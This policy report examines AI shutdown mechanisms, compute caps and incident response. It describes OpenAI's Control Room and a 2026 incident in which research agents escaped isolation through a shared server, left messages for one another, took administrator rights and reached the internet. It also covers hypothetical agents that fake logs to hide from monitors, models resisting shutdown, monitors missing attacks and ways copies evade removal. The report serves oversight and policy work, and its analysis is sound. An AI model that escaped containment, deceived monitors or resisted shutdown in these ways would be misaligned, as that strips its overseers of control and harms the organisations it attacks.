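Stopping the servers that run the model is more reliable, because an agent can't choose its next step without the model's output. OpenAI introduced Control Room in November 2026 to do this across its research infrastructure. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment, a central service gives the job an ID, which it must send with every request for model output. The server then checks that the job still has permission. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitoring system withdraws that permission. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) attributes the 35-second delay before the job stops to temporary storage that helps the servers handle the volume of requests. In that time, an agent that acted every five seconds could take seven more actions, and a thousand such agents could take 7,000.

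Cloud companies can suspend a customer's servers, and network companies can cut the connections. A data centre may have several connections run by different companies, and an agent may be able to stay online through one that officials miss. Colgan and colleagues add that the legal powers to compel these companies are untested, poorly suited to the purpose, or both. Restrictions on internet access can also have gaps. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI paused training its most powerful models, then resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

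Data centre staff can also disconnect the chips. This erases the working copy of the model from the chips' memory but not the saved file of weights, so anyone who controls the file can start the model again. Axios reports that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid operating licence. Whoever issued the licences could then stop a chip without its owner's help. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they need better protection against tampering. Barnett and colleagues put controls built into chips in their lowest category of readiness, but see no technological obstacle to controls at the data centre level.

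Cutting the electricity is the least precise and most disruptive measure, so Colgan and colleagues place it last on their six-step ladder of responses. Backup power can keep a data centre running through a long outage. After a fire at a Virginia substation in the summer of 2025, the data centres it served ran on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*. Disconnecting data centres can also disturb the supply to other customers. ZURB's *the grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* reports that when a power line near Washington went down, data centres drawing 3.1 gigawatts switched to backup power in about 30 seconds. Lights flickered from Virginia to Chicago, and the grid took 11 minutes to settle. An order to cut off several large data centres at once could disturb the grid in a similar way while the AI system kept running on backup power.

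### A customer misusing a hosted model

Suppose a criminal is using a commercial model to write malicious software. The developer can close the account within minutes, and other customers won't notice. Feldgoise and colleagues also mention filtering internet addresses, blocking the harness and disconnecting chips. Disconnecting chips would be a poor choice here because it would disrupt other customers, and the developer's system might send the criminal's requests to different chips. The top two levels are normally enough.

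The criminal may return with a new account or a stolen key. The developer could then turn off the capability for all new accounts until it had checked them, which would somewhat inconvenience honest customers. If the criminal moved to a competitor's model, the first developer's switch would no longer help, and the two companies would have to share what they knew. A shutdown would not remove malicious software the model had already written.

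### An agent running in its developer's data centre

Closing customer accounts does little when the developer is running the agent itself, as OpenAI was in July. The developer has to stop the model's output and cancel every credential the agent has used. It may also have to disconnect part of its network, because a program the agent started can keep running without the model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes the same limitation in Control Room, where a research job may continue after losing its permission, although it gets no more model output.

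Some of the damage will be on systems the developer doesn't control. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* reports that researchers have attributed more than 2,000 malicious packages to a swarm of OpenAI agents. The packages were uploaded in May to RubyGems, a public software library. Stopping the agents would have prevented further uploads, but RubyGems would still have had to remove the packages, and anyone who had installed one would have had to clean their own machine. A developer therefore needs a quick way to warn the organisations its agent has reached.

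Stopping the model servers and cancelling credentials will usually end this kind of incident, provided no copy of the weights exists outside the developer's systems. Feldgoise and colleagues expect shutdown to be harder if the developer doesn't know its agent has escaped. Several companies might then have to take broader measures together, and a widespread incident could justify more disruptive ones.

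### Copies on machines the developer does not control

Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so copies can run at many more sites, and these can be smaller and harder to detect. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a developer's model, customises it for cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a data centre. The licence gives the developer no control over the customised agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself and sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

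The developer can't stop this agent through customer accounts or its own servers, and nobody has a complete list of credentials to cancel. The data centre's operator can still disconnect the rented machines, which would stop the agent if every copy were in that building. If the operator refuses, a court order could force it to act, but that would take time.

Copies on personal computers around the world are much harder to stop. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing them through their internet addresses or with tools that recognise AI-written text, but they warn that this may be effectively impossible. To slow the spread, they also suggest that cloud companies, financial services and online job sites check that their customers are real people, which would make it harder for an AI system to rent servers or earn money.

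Responders would have to remove copies faster than the system made new ones. If the copies double every day and responders remove a share *s* of them daily, the number changes each day by a factor of

2(1 − *s*)

If 1,000 copies of an AI system doubled every day, removing 40% a day would still let the number grow by a fifth daily. Removing 75% would halve it each day, leaving fewer than one copy on average after ten days. A single operation that removed 99% would leave ten copies, which would grow to more than 1,000 within a week. If identity checks slowed doubling to once every three days, removing 21% a day would be enough to make the number fall, compared with just over 50% when copies double daily. Colgan and colleagues accept that shutting down an agent is unlikely to work if it can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

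### What a working shutdown capability requires

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a shutdown capability, but a documented capability can still fail when used. Operators first need a current list of every running copy and every credential their agents hold. Control Room's job IDs provide part of this, and The Insider reports that OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system. Credentials are harder to list completely because agents may create accounts that nobody has recorded.

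The switch must also work even if the system it is meant to stop does not cooperate. In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. According to Raj, OpenAI built Control Room's stop into the servers that run its models because researchers' own code is decentralised and changes often. An agent that altered its own job's code should therefore still lose access to the model.

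Staff on duty need authority to use the switch without calling a meeting. Colgan and colleagues warn that people may not agree quickly enough that a system is out of control, and that a capable system might cause this delay by deceiving or persuading them. A sensible rule would let any engineer on duty stop a single job but require two people to withdraw a product that millions use. OpenAI has automated part of the decision. According to The Insider, a model monitors the training of OpenAI's frontier models and can stop a job through Control Room.

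Automated monitors still miss many attacks. Anthropic tested one on 40 simulated attacks, running ten trials of each. The monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time, according to Axios. Control Room's 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automated system has decided to intervene.

Drills can show whether people are ready to make these decisions. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was behind the attack. An exercise like this can't show whether a server will stop, so engineers also have to halt real jobs without warning, time how long they take to stop and practise restarting them. CIOL points out that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room, and no figures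 on how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms.

After a stop, operators have to confirm that it worked, using evidence that the AI system cannot alter. The false logs in Colgan's example would not have been reliable evidence. Network companies could check whether traffic had ended, the data centre could check whether its chips were still drawing the power needed for heavy computing, and organisations under attack could report whether the attack had stopped.

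Companies must protect the switch from their own mistakes as well as from attackers. In an account of a service disruption, OpenAI describes stronger testing for major changes to its control plane, the software that manages large groups of servers, and says it was adding a circuit breaker to prevent large unintended changes.

If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests until it is working again, which engineers call failing closed. This suits research, where an interruption mostly delays work. A public service that hospitals use might need a duplicate control system instead, because an attacker could otherwise shut down the service by disabling the control system. OpenAI has separate systems for withdrawing its public models, according to Raj.

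### Published and stolen weights

Developers cannot recall an open-weight model. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, take up a terabyte. That fits on an ordinary hard drive, and someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download it in a little over two hours. Websites can remove the file, but people who have already downloaded it will still have their copies.

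Running the model is harder than storing it. At that size, the weights alone would fill 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, although compressed versions would need fewer. Cloud companies could therefore stop many users by refusing to run the model, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group with its own hardware.

Stolen weights create the same problem, and the developer may not know who has them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments seek stronger security for model weights and algorithmic techniques. Barnett and colleagues list two technical ideas that could limit the damage after a leak: models that run only on particular hardware, and models that nobody can retrain to unlock dangerous capabilities. They put both in their lowest category of readiness. Restricting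 the release of dangerous open-weight models needs no new technology, but it has to happen before publication, so it counts as ordinary mitigation.

### Hospitals, banks and utilities

A shutdown can also endanger people who rely on the model. A hospital might use it to sort urgent messages, a bank to detect fraud and a utility to plan repairs. If the model stopped without warning, these organizations might not have enough staff to do the work by hand.

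The developer and the hospital may both be unaware that the hospital depends on the model. The hospital might buy scheduling software that sends every request to another company's model. According to TechRadar, most businesses know little about this supply chain, and an application in a Frankfurt data centre may call a model hosted elsewhere. A developer unaware of the dependence could not warn the hospital, and the hospital might choose a backup product that relied on the same model.

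ITPro advises organisations to plan for a shutdown. To do this well, an organisation would list every task that depends on AI, decide which ones staff would do by hand, and test a substitute that runs on a different developer's model. Developers could keep a register of critical customers and let them continue using a restricted version of the model during an emergency. But developers would need to be able to withdraw this access, because an AI agent might be using credentials stolen from one of these customers, such as a hospital.

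Barnett and colleagues recommend fail-safe mechanisms in the stock market, the power grid and supply chains, where an AI system could set off a chain of failures. The same mechanisms could limit the damage if the sudden loss of an AI service started the chain.

### Extreme options against a rogue AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do if a rogue AI were spreading around the world and catastrophe were imminent. Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, looked at three measures that might have global reach and that the country might be able to take quickly on its own. He left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres.

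The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, producing electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how well this would work against modern equipment. A windowless building with metal siding would cut the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take roughly 50 to 100 to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The pulses could also cripple the power and communications that people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might retaliate because the explosions would look like a first strike. Vermeer concludes that this option may not be viable.

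A global internet shutdown might contain the AI but would not destroy it. One method would target the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Stopping the routing of traffic would require controlling many companies at once, most of them probably abroad. Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still, because it has over 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Even a partial shutdown could disrupt financial systems and public safety, and people would have to organise the response without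 the internet.

The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Programs that Vermeer calls "digital vermin" would spread to the same machines and use up their computing power, while "hunter/killer" programs would find the rogue AI and delete it. He considers this approach more likely to work than the other options, partly because the hunters could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever computers it could find. But these tools are still speculative, and a program independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself escape human control.

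Countries could combine these measures, but Vermeer doubts that would be enough. He recommends that governments plan coordinated responses in advance and put great weight on preventing such a crisis. His conclusions apply to an extremely capable AI that has already spread worldwide, so they don't show that smaller measures would fail against a weaker system or one still in a single data centre.

### Is "kill switch" the wrong name?

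Critics object that "kill switch" suggests a single control that stops everything. In the TechRadar article, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues that most large organisations run thousands of models, agents and outside services, and that shutting them all down because one agent misbehaved would do more damage than the agent. The executive recommends cancelling the agent's access to a particular system instead. The British government rejected Lord Clement-Jones's proposal to add a kill switch to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, saying that Britain could not simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere.

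Helen Toner, CSET's executive director and a former member of OpenAI's board, agrees that no single switch can solve every problem. Some AI systems may run on computers outside American jurisdiction, or without any human in charge. But she says emergency overrides at different layers can deal with some of the challenges, according to NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*.

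The critics are right about the name, but their argument against shutdown capabilities is weaker. Cancelling one agent's access is a shutdown measure, and someone must have the authority and technical means to do it quickly. TechRadar's article also argues that no emergency power would have prevented the RubyGems uploads, which it blames on poor configuration and monitoring. Even if that's true, stopping the agents after the first hundred uploads would have kept more than 1,900 malicious packages out of the library.

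## How caps on computing power work

Stopping a system that has misbehaved leaves its developer free to train a more capable one. A compute cap is meant to prevent or delay that.

### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a paper from the research institute GovAI, gives four reasons why governments can control computing power, or compute, more easily than data or algorithms. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. A supplier can refuse to sell someone a chip, whereas anyone who knows an algorithm can pass it on. Officials can count chips and calculate how many operations they perform. Finally, very few companies make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

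Another advantage is that a developer can estimate the FLOP for a training run before it starts. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* points out that nobody can know what a model can do until someone has trained it, and by then it may be too late to contain it. But FLOP indicates capability only roughly, because a smaller run with better data and algorithms can produce a better model.

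### Three kinds of cap

A standing cap forbids all training runs above a fixed size. Neither the United States nor the European Union has one. Under their laws, compute thresholds determine which developers have extra duties, such as testing and reporting, but a developer that meets those duties may train a model of any size. The most detailed proposal for a standing cap is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

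An emergency throttle would apply to existing data centres, and only after a trigger. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, suggests a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce the pause by making companies use all their compute for inference, which means answering requests. Hospitals and banks would keep their AI services, so a throttle should cost far less than a shutdown. But AI agents doing research also run on inference, so the order would have to specify inference for outside customers.

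The pending House bills would provide parts of a system for capping computing power. An order under the FRONTIER Act could suspend training, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to reduce a running system's computing power.

The third kind limits how much compute a company may devote to AI systems that do AI research. California's November 2026 report proposes this power.

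### How long a training run takes

A leading AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 is rated at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, but during training it spends much of its time waiting for data. If 40% of its capacity does useful work, it performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. The length of a training run is then

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × useful operations per second)

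100,000 chips take about 29 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and 10,000 chips take about 290 days. The table shows how long 1,000 chips would need to reach various thresholds. The costs are scaled up from MIRI's estimate of about $1 million for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

| FLOP | Time on 1,000 chips | Rough cost | What the threshold does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 7 hours | $10,000 | Draft treaty: larger runs need approval and monitoring |
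| 10<sup>23</sup> | 3 days | $100,000 | Draft treaty: ban on larger post-training runs |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 29 days | $1 million | Draft treaty: ban on larger training runs |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 9.5 months | $10 million | EU AI Act: extra duties (in force). Sanders and Casar bill: pause (pending) |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 8 years | $100 million | Senate Bill 53: safety duties (in force). FRONTIER Act: duties and emergency orders (pending) |

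### A limit in FLOP or in dollars

The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold at $100 million of compute. This is currently close to a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours at the rate above. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs $139 million and the bill would cover the model, but at $1.40 an hour the run costs $97 million and the bill would not cover it.

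As computing gets cheaper, a FLOP threshold and a dollar threshold will cover increasingly different sets of models. Suppose the price of an operation halves every two years. After four years, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would cost a quarter as much, so a FLOP threshold would cover smaller companies than it does now. But $100 million would buy four times as many operations, so a dollar threshold would exempt larger models. A dollar test is better for targeting companies with large budgets, and a FLOP test for targeting models of a certain size. The tests in the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, include both 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which a commission could adjust, and $500 million a year of spending on AI research and development.

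Counting FLOP also requires a rule about which operations count, because chips work faster on less precise numbers. MIRI says 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which implies about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second from each chip. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>, the same chips would need almost five years. A developer and a regulator who used different rules could disagree by a factor of 2.5 about the size of the same run.

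### Enforcing a cap step by step

Barnett and colleagues list the tools a government would need and grade how ready each one is. A high grade means the tool faces no technological hurdles, and a low grade means it has no working prototype.

**Locating chips.** Officials first have to find the chips. Manufacturers and distributors know where they shipped them, so tracking new shipments gets a high grade. Chips already sold are harder to find, so Scher and colleagues would combine sales records with mandatory reporting, intelligence work, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Chips that securely report their own location get a low grade.

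The United States already does some of this through export controls. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, describes a rule the Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to send chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100 chips. Data centres that refuse to answer questions about their customers come under suspicion of breaking the rule. ChinaTalk considers it uncertain whether the department will enforce the rule.

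The rule is meant to slow Chinese AI, and it does not limit the size of a training run. A cluster just small enough to fall outside it could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 38 days.

Under a cap, developers have to declare large training runs. In the European Union, they already must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A cap would also need reports from data centre owners, so that officials could check them against the developers' reports. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, proposes that chip holders report their computation to both a national agency and a new international one.

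Inspectors would count the chips in a data centre, check them against shipment records and find out what they were being used for. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while inference usually needs only small groups of chips, so the traffic between chips helps show which one is happening. Barnett and colleagues rate both periodic inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres highly. Neither has yet been used to enforce a cap on training.

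**Limits built into hardware.** A chip could enforce the cap itself, for example by blocking connection to a large cluster without permission. Such mechanisms get a low grade, but chips that can run models and not train them efficiently get a medium one. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed making only the second kind for about ten years. Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that these chips would restrict certain operations needed for training. People could keep using existing models, but inspectors would still have to check the training-capable chips already in data centres.

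**Power monitoring.** With cooling and other equipment, 100,000 H100s draw roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes, which would be hard to hide from a utility. Sixteen H100s draw only about 20 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an office building. Electricity use can also show whether a declared site is busier than its owner admits, but not what its chips are computing. Utilities already meter large customers, but using their records to police AI training is still only a proposal.

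These tools are much better at finding very large projects than small ones. Scher and colleagues would ban clusters of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. MIRI concedes that governments probably couldn't monitor clusters of that size reliably.

### How better algorithms erode a cap

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today will take 10<sup>26</sup>/*g*<sup>*t*</sup> FLOP after *t* years.

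| Years from now | FLOP needed if *g* = 3 | FLOP needed if *g* = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

MIRI cites a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that put the gain at a factor of about 3 a year, but adds that the trend in more recent data appears much faster. The column for 16 illustrates a faster rate. The estimates may differ partly because they measure different things. A developer copying a capability that someone else has already demonstrated can reduce the computing power needed faster than the first developer could, and a cap has to account for both kinds of developer.

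If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that now takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train would come within the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP after a little over four years. If it improves sixteenfold a year, that would take 20 months. After two years at the faster rate, someone with 1,000 chips could train the equivalent of a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today in 11 days.

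The obvious response is to keep lowering the cap, a task *Keep the Future Human* would give to the international agency. This works for a while, but each reduction subjects smaller clusters and more harmless projects to the cap. After enough reductions, inspectors would have to look for equipment that any mid-sized company might own.

The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well. Developers with permission to train above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP could use only algorithms that existed before the treaty, and monitors would flag any newer ones. Barnett and colleagues list still more intrusive options, such as tracking where leading researchers work and monitoring their computers. Those options would turn a cap on chips into controls on scientists, which are much harder to justify and enforce.

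A cap might somewhat slow the algorithmic progress that makes it less effective. Researchers usually test new algorithms on large numbers of chips, so they would probably find fewer improvements if the cap also limited experiments. Nobody knows how large that effect would be.

### Many small sites, and compute spent after training

A developer could try to avoid detection by spreading a training run over many buildings. A hundred sites with 1,000 chips each have as much capacity as one site with 100,000 chips, but each small site draws only about 1.4 megawatts. The sites lose some time exchanging results over slower connections, though developers have found ways to exchange them less often. A cap therefore has to apply to the whole run, and inspectors need a way to tell when distant machines are working on the same model.

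Even the 16-chip rule has this problem. Five hidden clusters of 16 chips each could together reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about a year if they lost no time to slow connections. At the faster rate that MIRI assumes, two clusters would be enough.

Developers can also improve a model by post-training it or by letting it do more computation before it answers. The draft treaty bans post-training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a tenth of its main limit. People could continue to use and adapt old models, but the post-training limit would apply to them too. Regulators would have to add up successive rounds of post-training. Otherwise, a developer could get around the limit by splitting a large round into several small ones.

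Computing power used to run models is harder to limit, because a cap on training doesn't cover it. A company that could no longer train larger models could use the same 100,000 chips to run many copies of its best existing model and have them work on better algorithms.

### California's cap on AI-run research

California's proposal addresses that use of chips. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a power to cap "the development and use" of recursive self-improvement. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, companies would report every quarter how they divide their compute, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

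The cap depends on those reports being accurate. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that the same is true of nearly every limit on AI research short of switching off the chips, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored compute.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how a company could produce reports that outsiders can check:

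1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the owner, the type of chip, the time it took and the code or model it used.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-hours.
3. Staff and AI classifiers sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't. Work that does both, such as some safety research, counts as making AI more capable.
4. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as not improving capabilities.
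5. An independent auditor checks the results.

In Dean and Larsen's invented example, 64% of a company's compute goes to research that makes AI more capable and 19% to serving customers. They concede that a company under pressure to hide something could defeat the basic version of this system, but they think extra auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%.

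In a summary of the same proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap on all such research, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid AI-driven progress) by about a year. They call the estimate rough and think a year's delay probably would not be enough to prevent disaster. Their cap is broader than California's, which covers research done by AI systems.

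A cap set as a percentage can also weaken over time, because a company's total computing power can grow. In the example, the total subject to the cap is 66% once it includes customer data that feeds back into training, so a 15% cap would cut research compute by a factor of 4.4. But Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. If one company's supply grew at that rate, its research compute would return to the original amount after about 15 months, even under the 15% cap. Legislators could avoid this by also capping the number of chip-hours.

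AI research is also hard to define in law, and Wiblin warns that companies could relabel it as something else unless the definition is tight. An engineer who asks an AI agent to fix a bug in training software is in some sense using AI for AI research, but that is far from a model designing its successor. The law would restrict ordinary programming if it covered both, but it might never apply if it covered only models designing their successors.

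None of this is law yet. According to CalMatters, legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on the recommendations, but Wiblin notes that this cap was not among the several Becerra named when he welcomed the report. A law passed in the normal way in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. The legislature could make it take effect sooner with a two-thirds vote, or the governor could call a special session. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, think California could pass such a limit early in 2027. They also report that the revised FRONTIER Act adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, which might let federal officials act against it too.

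### The Off Switch plan and the draft treaty

A state or national cap cannot bind foreign developers, so Barnett and Scher want governments to build the Off Switch together and then use it for a worldwide Halt. They compare this plan with three alternatives: an American government race to build advanced AI, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects. They rate their plan's risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low, and its risk of locking in a bad political order, such as a global dictatorship, as middling. These ratings come from advocates of the plan, who admit that it is hard to implement, delays AI's benefits and is "not a complete strategy".

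MIRI published the draft treaty in November 2025 as an example of how such a halt could work. The United States and China would lead an executive council, which could admit other powers. The two countries would each run their own checks on the other. Countries that joined would get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused could face export controls and sanctions, and members could disrupt a project to build superintelligence if nothing else worked.

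The treaty's limits are strict enough that they would have banned the training of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. MIRI's researchers do not think such models pose the danger the treaty is meant to prevent. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation would produce a superintelligence, and because they expect algorithms to improve before any treaty takes effect. They describe the choice as a gamble whether the limit is high or low, and would let negotiators change the numbers.

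The gamble is reasonable if the chance of extinction is close to the 10% that Scher and colleagues use. For someone who puts it at 0.1%, a ban on training runs that cost $1 million is very hard to defend. Scher and colleagues also accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and propose building up to it in stages.

### Rivals who do not join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, developers in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

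ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a more hopeful conclusion about slowing down. It also puts Chinese developers six or seven months behind American ones, but estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if they couldn't follow American work. Chinese developers learn from American models' answers, published methods and proven shortcuts, so they would have less to learn from if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk expects limits on American compute to shrink the American lead considerably but not eliminate it.

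That reply to the objection is fair for a moderate limit that lasts for months, but not for a complete halt by one country. Chinese companies can do original research, and over several years they would overtake an American industry that had stopped. Unlike a short emergency throttle, a long-standing cap therefore needs an agreement with China.

### Lost benefits and idle chips

A cap also means losing the benefits that better models would have brought to medicine, science and productivity. The draft treaty reduces this loss by letting people use existing models and by inviting exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing. These exceptions help specialised tools more than general ones. If the next general model would have helped find a cure for a disease, patients would have to wait longer for that cure, and if the cap lasted decades, it would come too late for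 many of them.

Critics also worry about what happens when a cap ends. Suppose a cap holds training at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for two years while the chip supply grows tenfold and algorithms become nine times as efficient. When the cap ends, developers could train a model with the equivalent of 90 times as much computation, and society would get two years of progress at once. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a "blunder" to halt AI and later resume from a worse position, though he is more open to slowing AI down.

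Governments could reduce the jump by lifting the cap in steps. If they doubled the limit every three months, developers would need about ten months to use the tenfold increase in chips. Investors might also buy fewer chips if they could not use them for training, although customer demand would keep many data centres growing. More drastically, governments could limit the chips themselves, either by allowing only inference chips to be made or by adopting what Barnett and colleagues call a chip production moratorium. Rival states could verify a moratorium fairly easily because chip factories are few, large and fragile. None of these measures would remove the part of the jump that comes from better algorithms.

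The objection is weakest against a brief throttle. If algorithms improve threefold in a year and chips grow at the forecast rate, a 30-day halt to training would lead to a jump of only about 20% when training resumed.

### Does a standing cap count as narrow?

A standing cap is a broad measure, like a licence or a general pause, rather than a narrow backstop, even at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, where it would bind only the richest developers. It restricts every training run above the limit from the first day, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and it has no natural end. Its supporters have to show that training large models is dangerous enough to stop in general, which is a much stronger claim than that officials should be able to stop one dangerous run.

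An emergency throttle can be narrow, but only if it names the companies or data centres it covers, follows a published trigger and expires unless officials renew it. California's research cap would be a backstop, based on unusually good information, if the state could impose it only on evidence of an imminent danger and for a fixed period. If the state set a percentage and left it in place, the cap would be ordinary regulation of AI research.

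Preparation for both has to start early. Officials could not enforce a throttle without a register of large clusters, with regular reports on how companies use them. The register would not restrict any model. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking of AI chips to begin soon, because tracking gets harder as the number of chips grows.

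## Incident response from first alert to restart

Before anyone can use a shutdown or compute cap in an AI emergency, someone has to notice the problem and judge how serious it is. Afterwards, someone has to decide whether the system may run again. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began stopping them less than six hours after the alert that led it to act, but by then its staff had been seeing warning signs for almost eight weeks.

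### Eight steps

Companies already have response plans for cyberattacks, and a plan for an AI incident can follow much the same steps. The times in this table are rough targets for a fast-moving agent. The 30-minute target for verification is OpenAI's, and the reporting deadlines come from laws and proposals.

| Step | Who acts | On what information | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Developer's monitors, or a victim's | Odd network traffic, an agent's written reasoning, misuse of credentials | Minutes |
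| Verify | Engineers on duty | Logs and the agent's own record of its actions | 30 minutes |
| Classify severity | Duty engineer, then a safety lead | What the agent has done and what it could reach next | Within an hour |
| Contain | Duty engineer, then hosting companies or officials if needed | Lists of running copies and credentials | Seconds to hours |
| Notify | Developer | Which outside systems the agent touched | Victims at once, governments within 24 hours to 15 days |
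| Investigate | Developer and independent reviewers | Preserved logs, messages and weights | Weeks |
| Decide on restart | Someone outside the team that wants the run | Evidence that the cause is gone | Days to weeks |
| Change the rules | Developer and lawmakers | Findings of the investigation | Months |

The order of these steps is flexible. If stopping the system would cause little disruption, an engineer should contain the incident before verifying the alert. Victims also need early notice, because only they can reset their own passwords and clean their machines.

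### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives dates for most of these steps. The company meant to keep its agents off the internet and, in most tests, apart from one another. But the agents could install software through a shared server running a program called Artifactory. On 12 May, an agent used that server to leave a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, some agents had used the server to get onto the internet.

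An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access around that time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the next alarms did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They also saw that the agents were using the server to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before and kept using them for more than a week.

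The agents' heavy traffic took the server down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone had taken it over, so they shut it down and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

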